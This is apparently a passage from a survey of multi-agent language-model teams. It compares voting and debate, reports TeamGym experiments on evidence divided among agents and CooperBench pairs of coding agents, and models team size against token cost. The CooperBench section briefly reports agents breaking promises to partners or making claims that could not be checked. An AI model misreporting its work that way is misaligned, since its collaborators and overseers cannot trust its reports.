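| Vote of five, no messages | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The Qwen model's advantage from voting comes entirely from an arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate scored 76%. On the other six tests, both methods scored about 73%. For the Llama model, voting still leads by about 2.5 points when the arithmetic test is excluded.

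Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief is a tally of answers. Suppose the tally stands at 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, so the agent's belief in the right answer is 70%. It then reads an answer from a colleague who is also right 70% of the time. With probability 0.7 its belief rises to 8/11, and with probability 0.3 it falls to 7/11. The average is

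0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7

So reading the answer doesn't change the agent's belief on average. Further rounds can bring the agents closer together but don't make them more likely to agree on the truth.

This explanation's weakness is that a tally gives good and bad arguments the same weight. If agents can recognise a sound proof, right answers should spread more easily than wrong ones. *When Debate Helps* (2026) found that debate added little to voting with one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, but had a lasting advantage over voting with a later one, Qwen3-4B. Whether debate is worth its tokens therefore depends partly on how well the model judges other agents' reasoning.

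Voting is still hard to beat with newer models. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 9-billion-parameter agents on six sets of tasks where every agent had the whole question. Debate, a shared message board and a coordinator that delegated work all failed to beat a vote with the same budget. A message board did beat the vote when a larger, 27-billion-parameter model reviewed the agents' answers and chose one, but the reviewer's greater ability may account for much of that gain.

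### When one reader has too much to read

The ceiling theorem assumes an ideal decision maker who reads a long file as well as a short one. *PACE* (2026) points out that the argument from the data processing inequality likewise requires that one agent's reasoning doesn't get worse as its context grows. If it does get worse, a team may outperform a single agent on identical evidence because each member reads less at a time.

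Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. Each transaction adds *k* = 400 tokens to its context, and every extra token raises the chance of a mistake at the next step by about λ = 0.000005. The alternative is to start a fresh agent for each transaction with a summary of *s* = 300 tokens, where each handoff adds about *h* = 0.02 to the chance of failure. The fresh agents do better if the number of transactions is greater than

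2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*) = 21.5

One agent should therefore handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a series of agents should handle longer ones. The best plan for the series is to hand off after every four or five transactions, because handing off after each one adds too much overhead. If extra context did no harm, λ would be zero and a single agent would always be at least as good as a series, as in the ceiling theorem.

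Those numbers are invented, but Anchan and Sen also measured the two effects on a real ledger task with one model. They used the measurements to predict that a team of agents handling five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent at about 10 transactions. The team did outperform the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but Anchan and Sen ran no shorter ledgers, so the predicted crossover point is untested.

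The benefit here comes from clearing the context. In the model, a single agent would gain just as much by writing a summary, deleting the old text and continuing. A developer with this problem may gain more from managing one agent's context better than from adding a second agent.

### New signals and second thoughts

If three independent attempts are each right 70% of the time, at least one is right 97.3% of the time. A majority vote is right only 78.4% of the time, so a better way of choosing among the attempts could add up to 19 percentage points. He et al. prove that no method that picks one of the answers can do better than 97.3%.

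One option is to ask the model to criticise its own work. Another is to run a test. Suppose the attempts are computer programs and a test passes every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. A program that passes is then correct with probability

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 96%

If the team submits the first of its three programs that passes the test, it succeeds 94% of the time. Suppose the team instead uses a critic that approves 90% of correct programs and 80% of wrong ones, because it tends to share the author's misunderstandings. The critic's approval raises the chance that a program is correct from 70% to only 72%, and submitting the first approved program also succeeds about 72% of the time. Counting votes would work better, provided the team can recognise that correct programs give the same results.

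In Ao and colleagues' framework, only a new signal can raise the limit on performance, and a critic that rereads the same context adds no new signal. A November 2026 revision of their paper includes a small experiment on this difference. A planner assigned appointments using short reports about which providers were available, and a reviewer checked the plan. The planner got 5 of 8 cases right. A reviewer with only the same reports also got 5 right, while a reviewer that could open the original records got all 8 right after reading 2.25 more records on average. Eight cases are few, but Ao and colleagues also calculated that the planner and the first reviewer had already made the best possible decisions from the reports, even though their average chance of error was 45%.

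Reviewing its answer can help a model that hasn't yet made the best use of its evidence. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, although models that already reason at length gain little. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained to check solutions ranked and improved its own competitive programming attempts without an outside judge. Adding tests improved the results further in preliminary experiments. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that when models repair their own programs, most of the improvement comes from the tests and little from the models' written comments on their mistakes.

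A test run doesn't always supply a new signal in the theorem's strict sense. If a program and its input are both in the context, an ideal reader could work out the output without running the program. The run is still useful to a language model because the computer avoids mistakes the model might make. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues more generally that computation can create usable information for an observer with limited computing power. By contrast, a test that calls a supplier's live ordering system can reveal a fact that isn't in the context, so even an ideal reader would have to run it.

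New material can also hurt an agent that doesn't use it ideally. In the March experiments, Ao and colleagues tried tools and retrieved text, and the extra material lowered accuracy in one condition. For Wikipedia, a figure caption gives a gain of 3.8 points, which doesn't match the main table. A developer should therefore test whether a search tool helps the model in use before giving it to every agent.

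Tests can share an author's mistakes too. Suppose a specification asks for deliveries "within five working days" and a model reads this as five calendar days. If the same model writes both the program and the expected results, the program will pass despite the error. A second copy of the model may well read the phrase the same way, so the expected results should come from the customer or past orders.

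## What is lost when the evidence is divided among agents

Team theory assumes that members who hold different evidence find what matters in it, report it and use what others report. LLM agents can fail at each step. An agent may miss the decisive clause in a long contract, find it but not report it, or report it to another agent that ignores it. Two sets of experiments published in 2026, one on documents and one on computer programs, measured how much teams lose through these failures.

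### Identifying the facts a decision needs

To measure what a team loses, a researcher has to know which facts the team needed. Park and colleagues built TeamGym from twelve existing collections of contracts, regulations, company filings, medical papers, code and similar material. For each problem, they looked for a set of pivotal facts, which together determine the answer but are not enough to do so if any one is missing.

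One problem is to find how many digital customers the US health company CVS has per billion dollars of revenue in each of three business segments, and which segment has the most. The four pivotal facts are the number of customers (47 million) and the three segments' revenues ($91.4 billion, $169.2 billion and $106.6 billion). Dividing the number of customers by each revenue gives 0.51, 0.28 and 0.44 million customers per billion dollars, so the first segment has the most. If four agents hold one fact each, none can work out even one ratio alone.

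To find such facts, Park and colleagues picked out candidate passages using the collections' annotations and a model's reasoning. When it was unclear whether a passage was needed, a model checked whether the answer was still certain without it. Two human specialists then reviewed 20 of the finished sets. Both judged all 20 sufficient, and in 18 of them they agreed that every fact was necessary. Code repair needed a looser definition, because many different repairs can be correct.

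Park and colleagues compared three conditions on the same problems:

1. One agent receives all the pivotal facts and decides.
2. Each member of a team receives one pivotal fact. A coordinator questions the members one at a time, gets 15 replies in total and decides.
3. The team works in the same way, but each member receives source documents that contain its fact, and has to find it.

They ran eight models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, three sizes of Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen3. These are the average success rates:

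| Problems | One agent with the facts | Team with the facts | Team with the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 90.4% | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| Merger agreements | 88.3% | 67.9% | 60.0% |
| Bank regulations | 88.9% | 47.9% | 18.1% |
| Chinese enforcement cases | 57.9% | 45.5% | 8.0% |
| US court cases | 62.5% | 30.2% | 20.2% |
| Tax calculations | 63.6% | 37.2% | 8.1% |
| Company filings, checking claims | 59.2% | 25.4% | 17.1% |
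| Company filings, calculations | 62.5% | 46.6% | 22.9% |
| Medical records | 79.3% | 44.8% | 12.5% |
| Biomedical papers | 49.4% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Questions about code | 49.2% | 34.8% | 8.2% |
| Code repair | 9.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Average | 63.4% | 40.5% | 20.6% |

Dividing the facts among the agents lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points, and making the agents find those facts in documents lowered it by another 19.9. The success rate fell least on the contract and merger problems, perhaps because the team only had to choose from a list of answers.

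### What an ideal team would have lost

A team of ideal agents would have lost little or nothing from dividing the facts. In the legal problems, a pivotal fact averaged about 100 tokens, and 15 replies were enough to ask every member for one. The coordinator could then have decided with the same facts as the lone agent. So almost all of the 22.9-point loss came from how the agents used their information, and the classical theory assumes that they use it perfectly. Code repair is an exception because its facts averaged more than 3,500 tokens each and were much harder to pass on in full.

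The agents sometimes failed in basic ways that a developer could fix without making them better at teamwork. On the CVS problem, a coordinator using Claude Haiku 4.5 asked 15 questions and got 15 empty replies, although the same model solved the problem alone. In the legal problems, a program had to read each reply in a fixed format and couldn't do so in 280 of 3,912 runs, nearly all with the two Claude models. When those runs are excluded, the loss from dividing the facts falls from 25.5 points to 20.5.

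Park and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once from the complete set of facts, which may also have widened the gap a little. Even so, GPT-5.5 was the best team member of the eight. On seven of the twelve collections, its team scored within 7 points of what it scored alone. The largest drops were on code repair, from 72% to 19%, and on questions about code, from 84% to 44%.

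### When one agent gets all the documents

The three conditions leave out a comparison that a developer would want. If the evidence is in long documents, the alternative to a team is one agent that reads all of them, since nobody has picked out the pivotal facts in advance. Park and colleagues ran this as a supplementary test. These are GPT-5.5's results on eight collections:

| Problems | One agent with all the documents | Team with the same documents |
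|---|---|---|
| Commercial contracts | 87% | 90% |
| Bank regulations | 89% | 56% |
| US court cases | 72% | 72% |
| Tax calculations | 40% | 22% |
| Company filings, checking claims | 37% | 63% |
| Company filings, calculations | 73% | 90% |
| Medical records | 31% | 38% |
| Biomedical papers | 31% | 20% |

The single agent averaged 57.5% and the team 56.4%, so with GPT-5.5 much of the loss in the team with documents comes from the difficulty of finding facts in long material, which a single agent faces too. The team's lead on company filings is less impressive than it looks, because the single agent gave no usable answer in 18 of those 60 problems and Park and colleagues counted these as wrong.

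Weaker models usually did better alone. Qwen3-235B, the larger of the two Qwen3 models, solved 94% of the bank-regulation problems with all the documents in one context and 6% as a team. But one agent can't always fit all the documents in its context. On the code questions, the combined documents exceeded GPT-5.5's context window in 11 of 32 problems and the other models' windows in most of them.

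### How a narrow question hides evidence

In those comparisons, a coordinator chose who spoke. Park and colleagues tested this communication structure against four others:

- In a round robin, the agents speak in a fixed order.
- In speaker selection, each speaker chooses the next.
- In simultaneous response, all the agents write at once without seeing each other's messages.
- In a broadcast, the coordinator puts the same question to everyone.

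They also varied who held the pivotal facts. Each agent could have one, some could share a fact, everyone could know one of them, one agent could have none, or one agent could have all but one. Which structure worked best depended on how the facts were distributed. The clearest explanation comes from a test on 59 problems about company filings, in which the agents worked from source documents and used the two Qwen3 models:

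| Who held the facts | Coordinator questions one agent at a time | Round robin |
|---|---|---|
| One fact each | 62.7% | 80.5% |
| One agent held all but one | 36.4% | 67.8% |

Concentrating the facts in one agent made results worse, especially when a coordinator asked the questions, even though in theory it should help because fewer facts have to be communicated. The coordinator rarely overlooked the right agent, since agents with pivotal facts spoke in 99% of cases when one of them held nearly all the facts. But it knew each agent only by a description of about five words, and it asked about one topic. An agent with five relevant facts answered that question and did not share the rest.

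Park and colleagues then replayed the runs with the same agents speaking in the same order and changed only the coordinator's messages. In some runs they added a list of the topics the agent had facts about and a request to report on each. In others they replaced the coordinator's question with "It is your turn to contribute."

| What the coordinator wrote | One fact each | One agent held all but one |
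|---|---|---|
| The original question | 65.5% | 37.3% |
| The original question and the list of topics | 69.2% | 50.6% |
| "It is your turn to contribute" | 71.5% | 64.1% |
| "It is your turn to contribute" and the list of topics | 74.3% | 70.9% |

Simply dropping the question raised success by 27 points when one agent held nearly everything, but by only 6 when each agent held one fact. In one run, the coordinator asked how a company recorded its restructuring fees. The agent also held facts about an acquisition, taxes and pay, and it reported two of its five pivotal facts. With the list of topics, it reported all five, and the team answered correctly in all three attempts.

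The designer in team theory doesn't have this problem, because they know what each member can observe and fix in advance what each should report. A coordinator that hasn't seen the documents has to guess what each agent has, so it should first ask each one for anything relevant to the whole task and save narrow questions for later.

### Whether agents should read each other first

The best structure also depended on which model made the final decision. When a Qwen3 model played every role and each agent held one fact, the team did better if agents could read earlier messages than if they all wrote at once. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision from the Qwen3 agents' messages, the team did best if the agents all wrote at once.

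Reading earlier messages lets an agent combine facts, but it also lets it build on another agent's mistake. To measure the two effects, Park and colleagues edited finished transcripts and had a model make the decision again. In one test, adding the agents' correct inferences to a list of the facts they had reported accurately raised success by 15 to 18 points when a Qwen3 model decided, and by 6 to 8 points when GPT-5.5 did. In another, deleting statements that repeated or extended an earlier error raised success by 6 to 8 points with messages from the larger Qwen3 model, but had no clear effect with messages from the smaller one.

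A strong decider can draw most of the inferences itself, so it gains less from agents that build on each other's work. If a developer pairs cheap agents with a strong decider, it may be better for the agents to report independently.

### When extra messages do harm

Messages from agents that have nothing relevant to report can also make a team do worse. Park and colleagues studied this with 44 tax problems and three models. Two agents held all the pivotal facts, and the other four to ten held none. All the agents wrote their messages at the same time, and a separate agent read them and decided.

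When the agents without pivotal facts had no documents either, the team solved about 70% of the problems. When those agents received source documents, success fell to 22.5%, although nothing had changed for the two agents that held the facts. Park and colleagues then froze every message and varied only which ones the deciding agent could see:

| Agents without pivotal facts had | Decider saw all messages | Decider saw only messages from the two fact-holders |
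|---|---|---|
| No documents | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| Source documents | 21.2% | 68.9% |

Removing the irrelevant agents' messages raised success from 21.2% to 68.9%, even though the decider already had all the remaining messages before the removal.

The theorem that more information can't hurt a team applies only to the best payoff the team could reach, so this result doesn't contradict it. The deciding agent could have ignored the extra messages and still solved about 69% of the problems.

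The messages did more harm to the stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-235B, than to the smaller Qwen3-32B. It is less clear why they did so much harm. The irrelevant agents wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem when they had documents and about 370 when they had none. The two fact-holders wrote about 200. The decider may have missed the relevant facts among so much text, or it may have accepted claims that contradicted them. The test can't separate these explanations. It also covers only one arrangement, in which one agent held nearly all the facts and all the agents wrote at once.

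Reporting only unusual news, as in the bakery, could have prevented the damage, but only if the agents had recognised that nothing in their long tax documents mattered.

### How long a message needs to be

Limiting the length of messages is a cruder way to keep them relevant. Park and colleagues capped each message at 32, 64, 128 or 256 tokens on 53 legal problems, with agents that had to find their facts in documents. Averaged over different limits on the agents' private notes, GPT-5.5 succeeded this often:

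| Longest message allowed | Commercial contracts | US court cases | All 53 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 76.4% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| 64 tokens | 72.2% | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| 128 tokens | 77.8% | 79.3% | 78.6% |
| 256 tokens | 79.2% | 72.4% | 75.5% |

Success rose from 55.3% when messages were limited to 32 tokens to 78.6% at 128, with no further gain at 256. The gain came almost entirely from the court cases. A contract problem usually had two pivotal facts and a list of possible answers, so a fragment of a message was often enough to pick the right one. A court case had about ten facts and needed a written answer, and a message cut off after 32 tokens could lose a date or condition that the answer had to include.

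Even at 128 tokens each, ten messages add up to less than a tenth of the team's documents for a court case, which total about 15,600 tokens. The agents could leave out most of what they read as long as they kept the right part. Qwen3-32B showed no consistent pattern. It solved at most 7% of the court cases at any message length, so something other than message length was limiting it.

In a separate test on the court cases, Park and colleagues limited how much of the conversation each agent could read before writing. When agents could read only 16 tokens of new text per turn, GPT-5.5's team solved 83% of the cases in one version of the test and 76% in the other, compared with 86% without a limit. The coordinator could still read everything, so the agents' facts reached the only place they were needed.

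### Training agents on the team's result

If poor decision rules cause most of the loss, training might improve those rules. Park and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning. The only reward was GPT-5.5's score for the team's final decision, with no separate reward for speaking, asking or passing on a fact.

| Problems | Score before training | Score after training |
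|---|---|---|
| Contracts, with a coordinator | 12.0% | 22.4% |
| Merger agreements, absent from training | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Company filings, checking claims | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Company filings, calculations, two or three agents | 54.1% | 67.7% |
| Company filings, calculations, four agents, absent from training | 25.5% | 40.8% |

The first two rows come from a team in which the coordinator and the other agents learned at the same time. After training, the coordinator questioned every agent on all 36 contract problems, up from 81%, and its questions averaged fewer than 13 words. It also consulted more widely on the merger agreements, where every agent took part in all 26 problems, up from 20 before training, but the score there hardly changed. The team had learned to consult everyone but not how to make good decisions about a new kind of document.

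Park and colleagues also tried training one role at a time, first the ordinary agents and then the coordinator. This method risks stopping at rules that are only person-by-person optimal, but it scored 23.3% on the contracts, about the same as joint training. The resulting team worked differently, though, with a coordinator that wrote questions of 48 words on average and consulted every agent on only two thirds of the problems. The gain didn't carry over to merger agreements either.

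The company-filings teams had no coordinator. Each speaker either chose the next speaker or ended the discussion and gave the answer. After training, every agent spoke on 87% of the problems used to select the model, up from 62%, and on 83% of the new four-agent problems, up from 63%. On the selection problems, better discussion accounted for the improvement in score. When Park and colleagues combined trained discussions with untrained final decisions, the score rose by about 7 points. Trained decisions added no clear improvement.

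On the new four-agent problems, however, the discussions contained 63% of the pivotal facts both before and after training. GPT-5.5 made no better decisions when it read the trained teams' discussions than when it read the untrained teams'. The trained teams reached a final decision more often, which probably explains much of their higher score.

### Two programmers and one program

The agents in TeamGym only have to pool facts and make one decision. In many teams each member also acts, and the actions have to fit together, as they did in the bakery with one oven. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of teamwork in *CooperBench*, using 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects.

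Each task has two features to add to the same program. The features are compatible, since the researchers wrote a solution containing both, but they usually require changes to the same lines of code. Two agents each receive the description of a different feature and work on separate copies of the program. Either agent can message the other at any time, and the message arrives before the recipient's next step. At the end, software merges the two copies and runs the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent receives both descriptions and does all the work.

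| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents | Fall in the number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Descriptions of this result give different figures. In the introduction to CooperBench and on its documentation site, the two best models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are reported to solve only 25% of tasks as pairs, about 50% fewer than alone. Those figures are rounded from 27% and 44%. An appendix gives an average loss of 41% across all five models, with easy and hard tasks weighted equally. The abstract gives 30%, which makes most sense as a minimum, because the smallest loss for any model on that weighted measure was 32%. The later conference version by Khatua and colleagues gives "at least 30%". All these losses are relative,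 so GPT-5's loss of 42% is a fall of 20 percentage points.

In the conference version, pairs of human programmers working on separate copies of the code solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints where agents solved three. The division of work therefore doesn't in itself explain the agents' result. The difficulty of the programming doesn't explain it either, because the best models also failed on about half of the tasks in which each agent could build its own feature alone.

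### What the programmers' messages achieved

The agents used up to 20% of their steps to send messages. The paper counts actions here, although the documentation site calls this a share of the token budget. The two shares can differ because a message and an edit can differ greatly in length. The messages were split about equally among plans, questions and progress reports.

Khatua and colleagues then removed the ability to send messages, and success hardly changed. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of tasks either way. The messages did help agents avoid conflicting edits. After a simple merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. But the merging software then repaired many conflicts automatically, mostly by keeping both agents' lines, and that removed the advantage.

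In one task, two agents had to add options to a function that sorts items into groups. One option decided whether "CA" and "ca" belong together, and the other reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages with more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. The first agent correctly planned to ignore capitalization unless the user asked otherwise. The second reported the opposite setting, and neither noticed the contradiction. Their instructions put emphasis on avoiding merge conflicts and giving exact line numbers, which may have encouraged the focus on line edits. Khatua and colleagues had tried several versions of the instructions, but rewording them helped only a little.

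To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it hadn't.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or made a claim that its partner couldn't check.
- In 26%, the agents failed to exchange what they needed to, for instance because one never answered a question.

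In the largest group of failures, agents don't use information they already have. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that was warned that adding a certain section would cause a conflict, and replied that it would add the whole section, including its partner's part. A longer message or another channel wouldn't have prevented that.

Broken promises cause trouble because neither agent can see the other's copy of the code, so each must rely on its partner's description of it. Khatua and colleagues suggest making promises easier to check, for example by pasting the exact first line of a new function into the message, or by testing the combined program before either agent finishes. A developer could do both with current models.

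In a small test on 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues also increased the number of agents. Two agents succeeded 68.6% of the time, three 46.5% and four 30.0%. If each extra agent brought one more feature, some of that fall was inevitable, because more features had to work. If each feature independently worked 83% of the time, all of them would work 69% of the time with two features, 57% with three and 47% with four. The larger teams did worse than that, so adding agents seems to have made each one's work less likely to succeed.

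## How many agents pay for themselves

In CooperBench, pairs of agents solved fewer tasks than one agent did, but teams did much better than single agents in other tests. The results differ partly because "how many agents?" can mean three things. A developer may want the team size that gives the best answer for a fixed number of tokens, the fastest answer, or the best answer regardless of cost.

### One job, three team sizes

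Suppose one agent needs 100 minutes to review a set of contracts. It spends 20 minutes reading the client's instructions and writing the final advice, and only one agent can do that part. It spends the other 80 minutes reading separate contracts, which several agents could read at once. Four agents finish in 20 + 80/4 = 40 minutes, 2.5 times as fast as one. The job takes at least 20 minutes with any number of agents, so no team can be more than 5 times as fast as one agent.

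This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a job gains from extra processors. If *n* workers can divide a share *p* of the work, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

The law leaves out coordination. If each agent after the first adds one minute, because whoever writes the advice has another report to read, the job takes 20 + 80/*n* + (*n* − 1) minutes. As in Radner's networks of processors, dividing the work among more agents saves less and less time, while combining the results takes longer. The example also assumes that each extra agent uses $2 of tokens and that the client values a minute at 50 cents.

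| Agents | Minutes | Value of the time the last agent saves | Cost of the last agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 2 | 61 | $19.50 | $2 |
| 3 | 48.7 | $6.17 | $2 |
| 4 | 43 | $2.83 | $2 |
| 5 | 40 | $1.50 | $2 |
| 9 | 36.9 | $0.06 | $2 |
| 10 | 37 | −$0.06 | $2 |

One agent uses the fewest tokens, nine finish soonest, and four give the client the most for the money.

Team theory's net value leads to a general stopping rule. Let *A*(*n*) be the value of the answer that *n* agents produce, *W*(*n*) the cost of waiting for it and *K*(*n*) the cost of the tokens. The net value is *A*(*n*) − *W*(*n*) − *K*(*n*), and one more agent raises it if

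[*A*(*n* + 1) − *A*(*n*)] + [*W*(*n*) − *W*(*n* + 1)] > *K*(*n* + 1) − *K*(*n*)

So the developer should add an agent as long as the better answer and the saved time are together worth more than the extra tokens, including those the other agents use to read its messages. In the classical theory, members already make the best use of what they know, so a new member can improve a decision only by bringing new evidence. The fifth agent in the example costs $2 and saves only $1.50 of time, but it would be worth adding if it could also open a record that made the advice $1 more valuable.

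### The same thinking budget for one agent or several

If every agent has the same evidence and nobody is in a hurry, the rule says to stop at one. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela tested nearly this case. They used two sets of questions, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that can be answered only by linking several facts, and four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. One agent could use the whole thinking budget, or a team could divide it in one of five ways:

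- in sequence, with each agent working on one step and passing on its result
- by subtask, with agents working on separate parts at the same time
- by role, with two solvers, a fact finder and a sceptic
- in a debate between two agents
- on independent answers, from which a judge picks one

These are the average accuracies over both sets and all four models:

| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequence | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Judge |
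|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, most of the teams did better than a single agent, but the models produced no useful reasoning with so few tokens. From 500 tokens upward, a single agent had the highest average accuracy. Its lead over the best team was 3 points at 1,000 tokens and 0.3 points at 10,000, so choosing between one agent and a team hardly affects accuracy when tokens are plentiful.

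A single agent wasn't always best. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a budget of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and a single agent scored 41.9%. Prompting the single agent to consider different readings of the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%, which closed most of the gap. The single agent had been stopping too early, and debate makes a model keep thinking.

The budget covered reasoning tokens but not prompts or final answers. Messages from other agents arrive as part of an agent's prompt, so the tokens teams used to read them were not counted. The budget was also only an upper limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 thinking tokens as a single agent and about 530 as a sequence of agents, although the figures for Gemini are approximate. Counting all tokens would have favoured the single agent even more.

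Tran and Kiela damaged the text that Qwen3 worked from, so that a single agent would use its context badly. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random words, one agent still did better than the sequence. At 70%, the sequence was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect, but deleting them or adding irrelevant sentences didn't give the sequence a lasting lead. Perhaps the separate steps gave the sequence more chances to filter out nonsense when the text was misleading or heavily obscured. Few developers work with documents in which 70% of the words are wrong, so the result shows that a crossover exists but gives little evidence of how often real projects reach it.

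### When reading leaves too little room to think

*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) models a debate in which each agent has a fixed number of tokens for everything it does. Reading each colleague's message takes *m* tokens, so an agent in a group of *n* has (*n* − 1)*m* fewer tokens for thinking. As an agent's thinking tokens increase, its chance of being right follows an S-shaped curve. The chance is close to zero when the agent has too few tokens to finish a solution, then rises steeply and levels off.

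Adding voters helps less and less, because their errors are correlated. As with Kohli's nine judges, *n* voters whose errors have correlation ρ count as *n*/(1 + ρ(*n* − 1)) effective votes. The best group is the one with the largest product of the right answer's lead over the most common wrong answer and the square root of the number of effective votes.

As an example, suppose each agent has 3,000 tokens, the question uses none of them, each message is 300 tokens long, and ρ is 0.2. Assume also that an agent with *g* tokens for thinking is right with probability 0.9*g*⁴/(*g*⁴ + 800⁴), and that all wrong agents give the same answer.

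| Agents | Tokens left for thinking | Chance that one agent is right | Effective votes | Strength of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 89% | 2.1 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 87% | 2.8 | 1.22 |
| 7 | 1,200 | 75% | 3.2 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 900 | 55% | 3.3 | 0.20 |

Five agents do best, and adding an eighth nearly ruins the vote. The limit is 3,000 tokens per agent, so five agents may use 15,000 in total. If the developer fixes the total for the whole team, the best team size under the same formulas is one agent for 3,000 tokens, three for 9,000 and four for 15,000. With 15,000 tokens and no messages, the developer could run seven agents, and their vote would be stronger than that of four agents who read each other's messages.

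The formula describes the vote before agents revise their answers, so debate could still do better if reading each other's answers improved their own. Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with independent voting in 980 settings, using five open models and four reasoning tasks and giving both methods the same context window and group size. Voting did at least as well in 93% of the settings, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%. Voting's advantage was largest when tokens were scarce.

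The waste grows with the size of the group. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a group of 30 agents debating a set of hard mathematics problems used about 64,000 input tokens per effective agent, compared with 1,400 when agents only corrected their own work.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Questions like these give a team little work to divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses tasks in which agents have to search, use tools and react to what they find. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, task set and team design, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some teams had a coordinator, some let all members write to each other, some did both, and some only joined the members' separate outputs.

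| Tasks | One agent | Best team design | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (coordinator) | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (all write to each other) | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (all write to each other) | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (separate outputs) | +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (coordinator and peers) | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (coordinator and peers) | −39% |

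Across all team designs and task sets, the average change was −0.3%.

The two extremes fit the stopping rule well. In the financial tasks, one agent could search regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, so each brought evidence the others didn't have. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe and placing the materials. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Those agents added messages but no evidence, and they couldn't save time because each step depended on the one before.

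Kim and colleagues gave single agents extra rounds of reasoning to match the teams' budgets, but their figures suggest that the match was incomplete. Teams with a coordinator succeeded about as often as single agents overall (46.3% against 46.6%) but had less than a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. Some of the gains may therefore have come from the extra tokens.

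The study also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This held in 15 of 16 cases on the software-repair and command-line tasks, but the office tasks are an exception. The statistical effect behind the threshold is also not firmly established when the analysis accounts for having only six task sets.

A second rule is that agents in teams of more than three or four have too little of the token budget left for reasoning. Kim and colleagues base this on a curve in which total turns grow faster than the number of agents. But when they varied team size directly, from one agent to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer agents when they all wrote to each other, which fits Geanakoplos and Milgrom's finding that fewer managers are needed when they are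 very able.

### How much sooner a team finishes

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had twenty small programming jobs, such as writing the functions of a mathematics library. In one version nearly all the jobs were independent, in another half of them formed a chain, and in a third most had to wait for others. The paper assumed that agents could do 90%, 50% and 20% of the work in parallel, respectively. For five agents, the law limits the speed-up to 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times.

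The speed-ups followed that order. On the highly parallel jobs, teams whose members had their jobs assigned in advance were typically 2.2 times as fast as one agent. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to it. Across all three versions, the median speed-up was 1.36.

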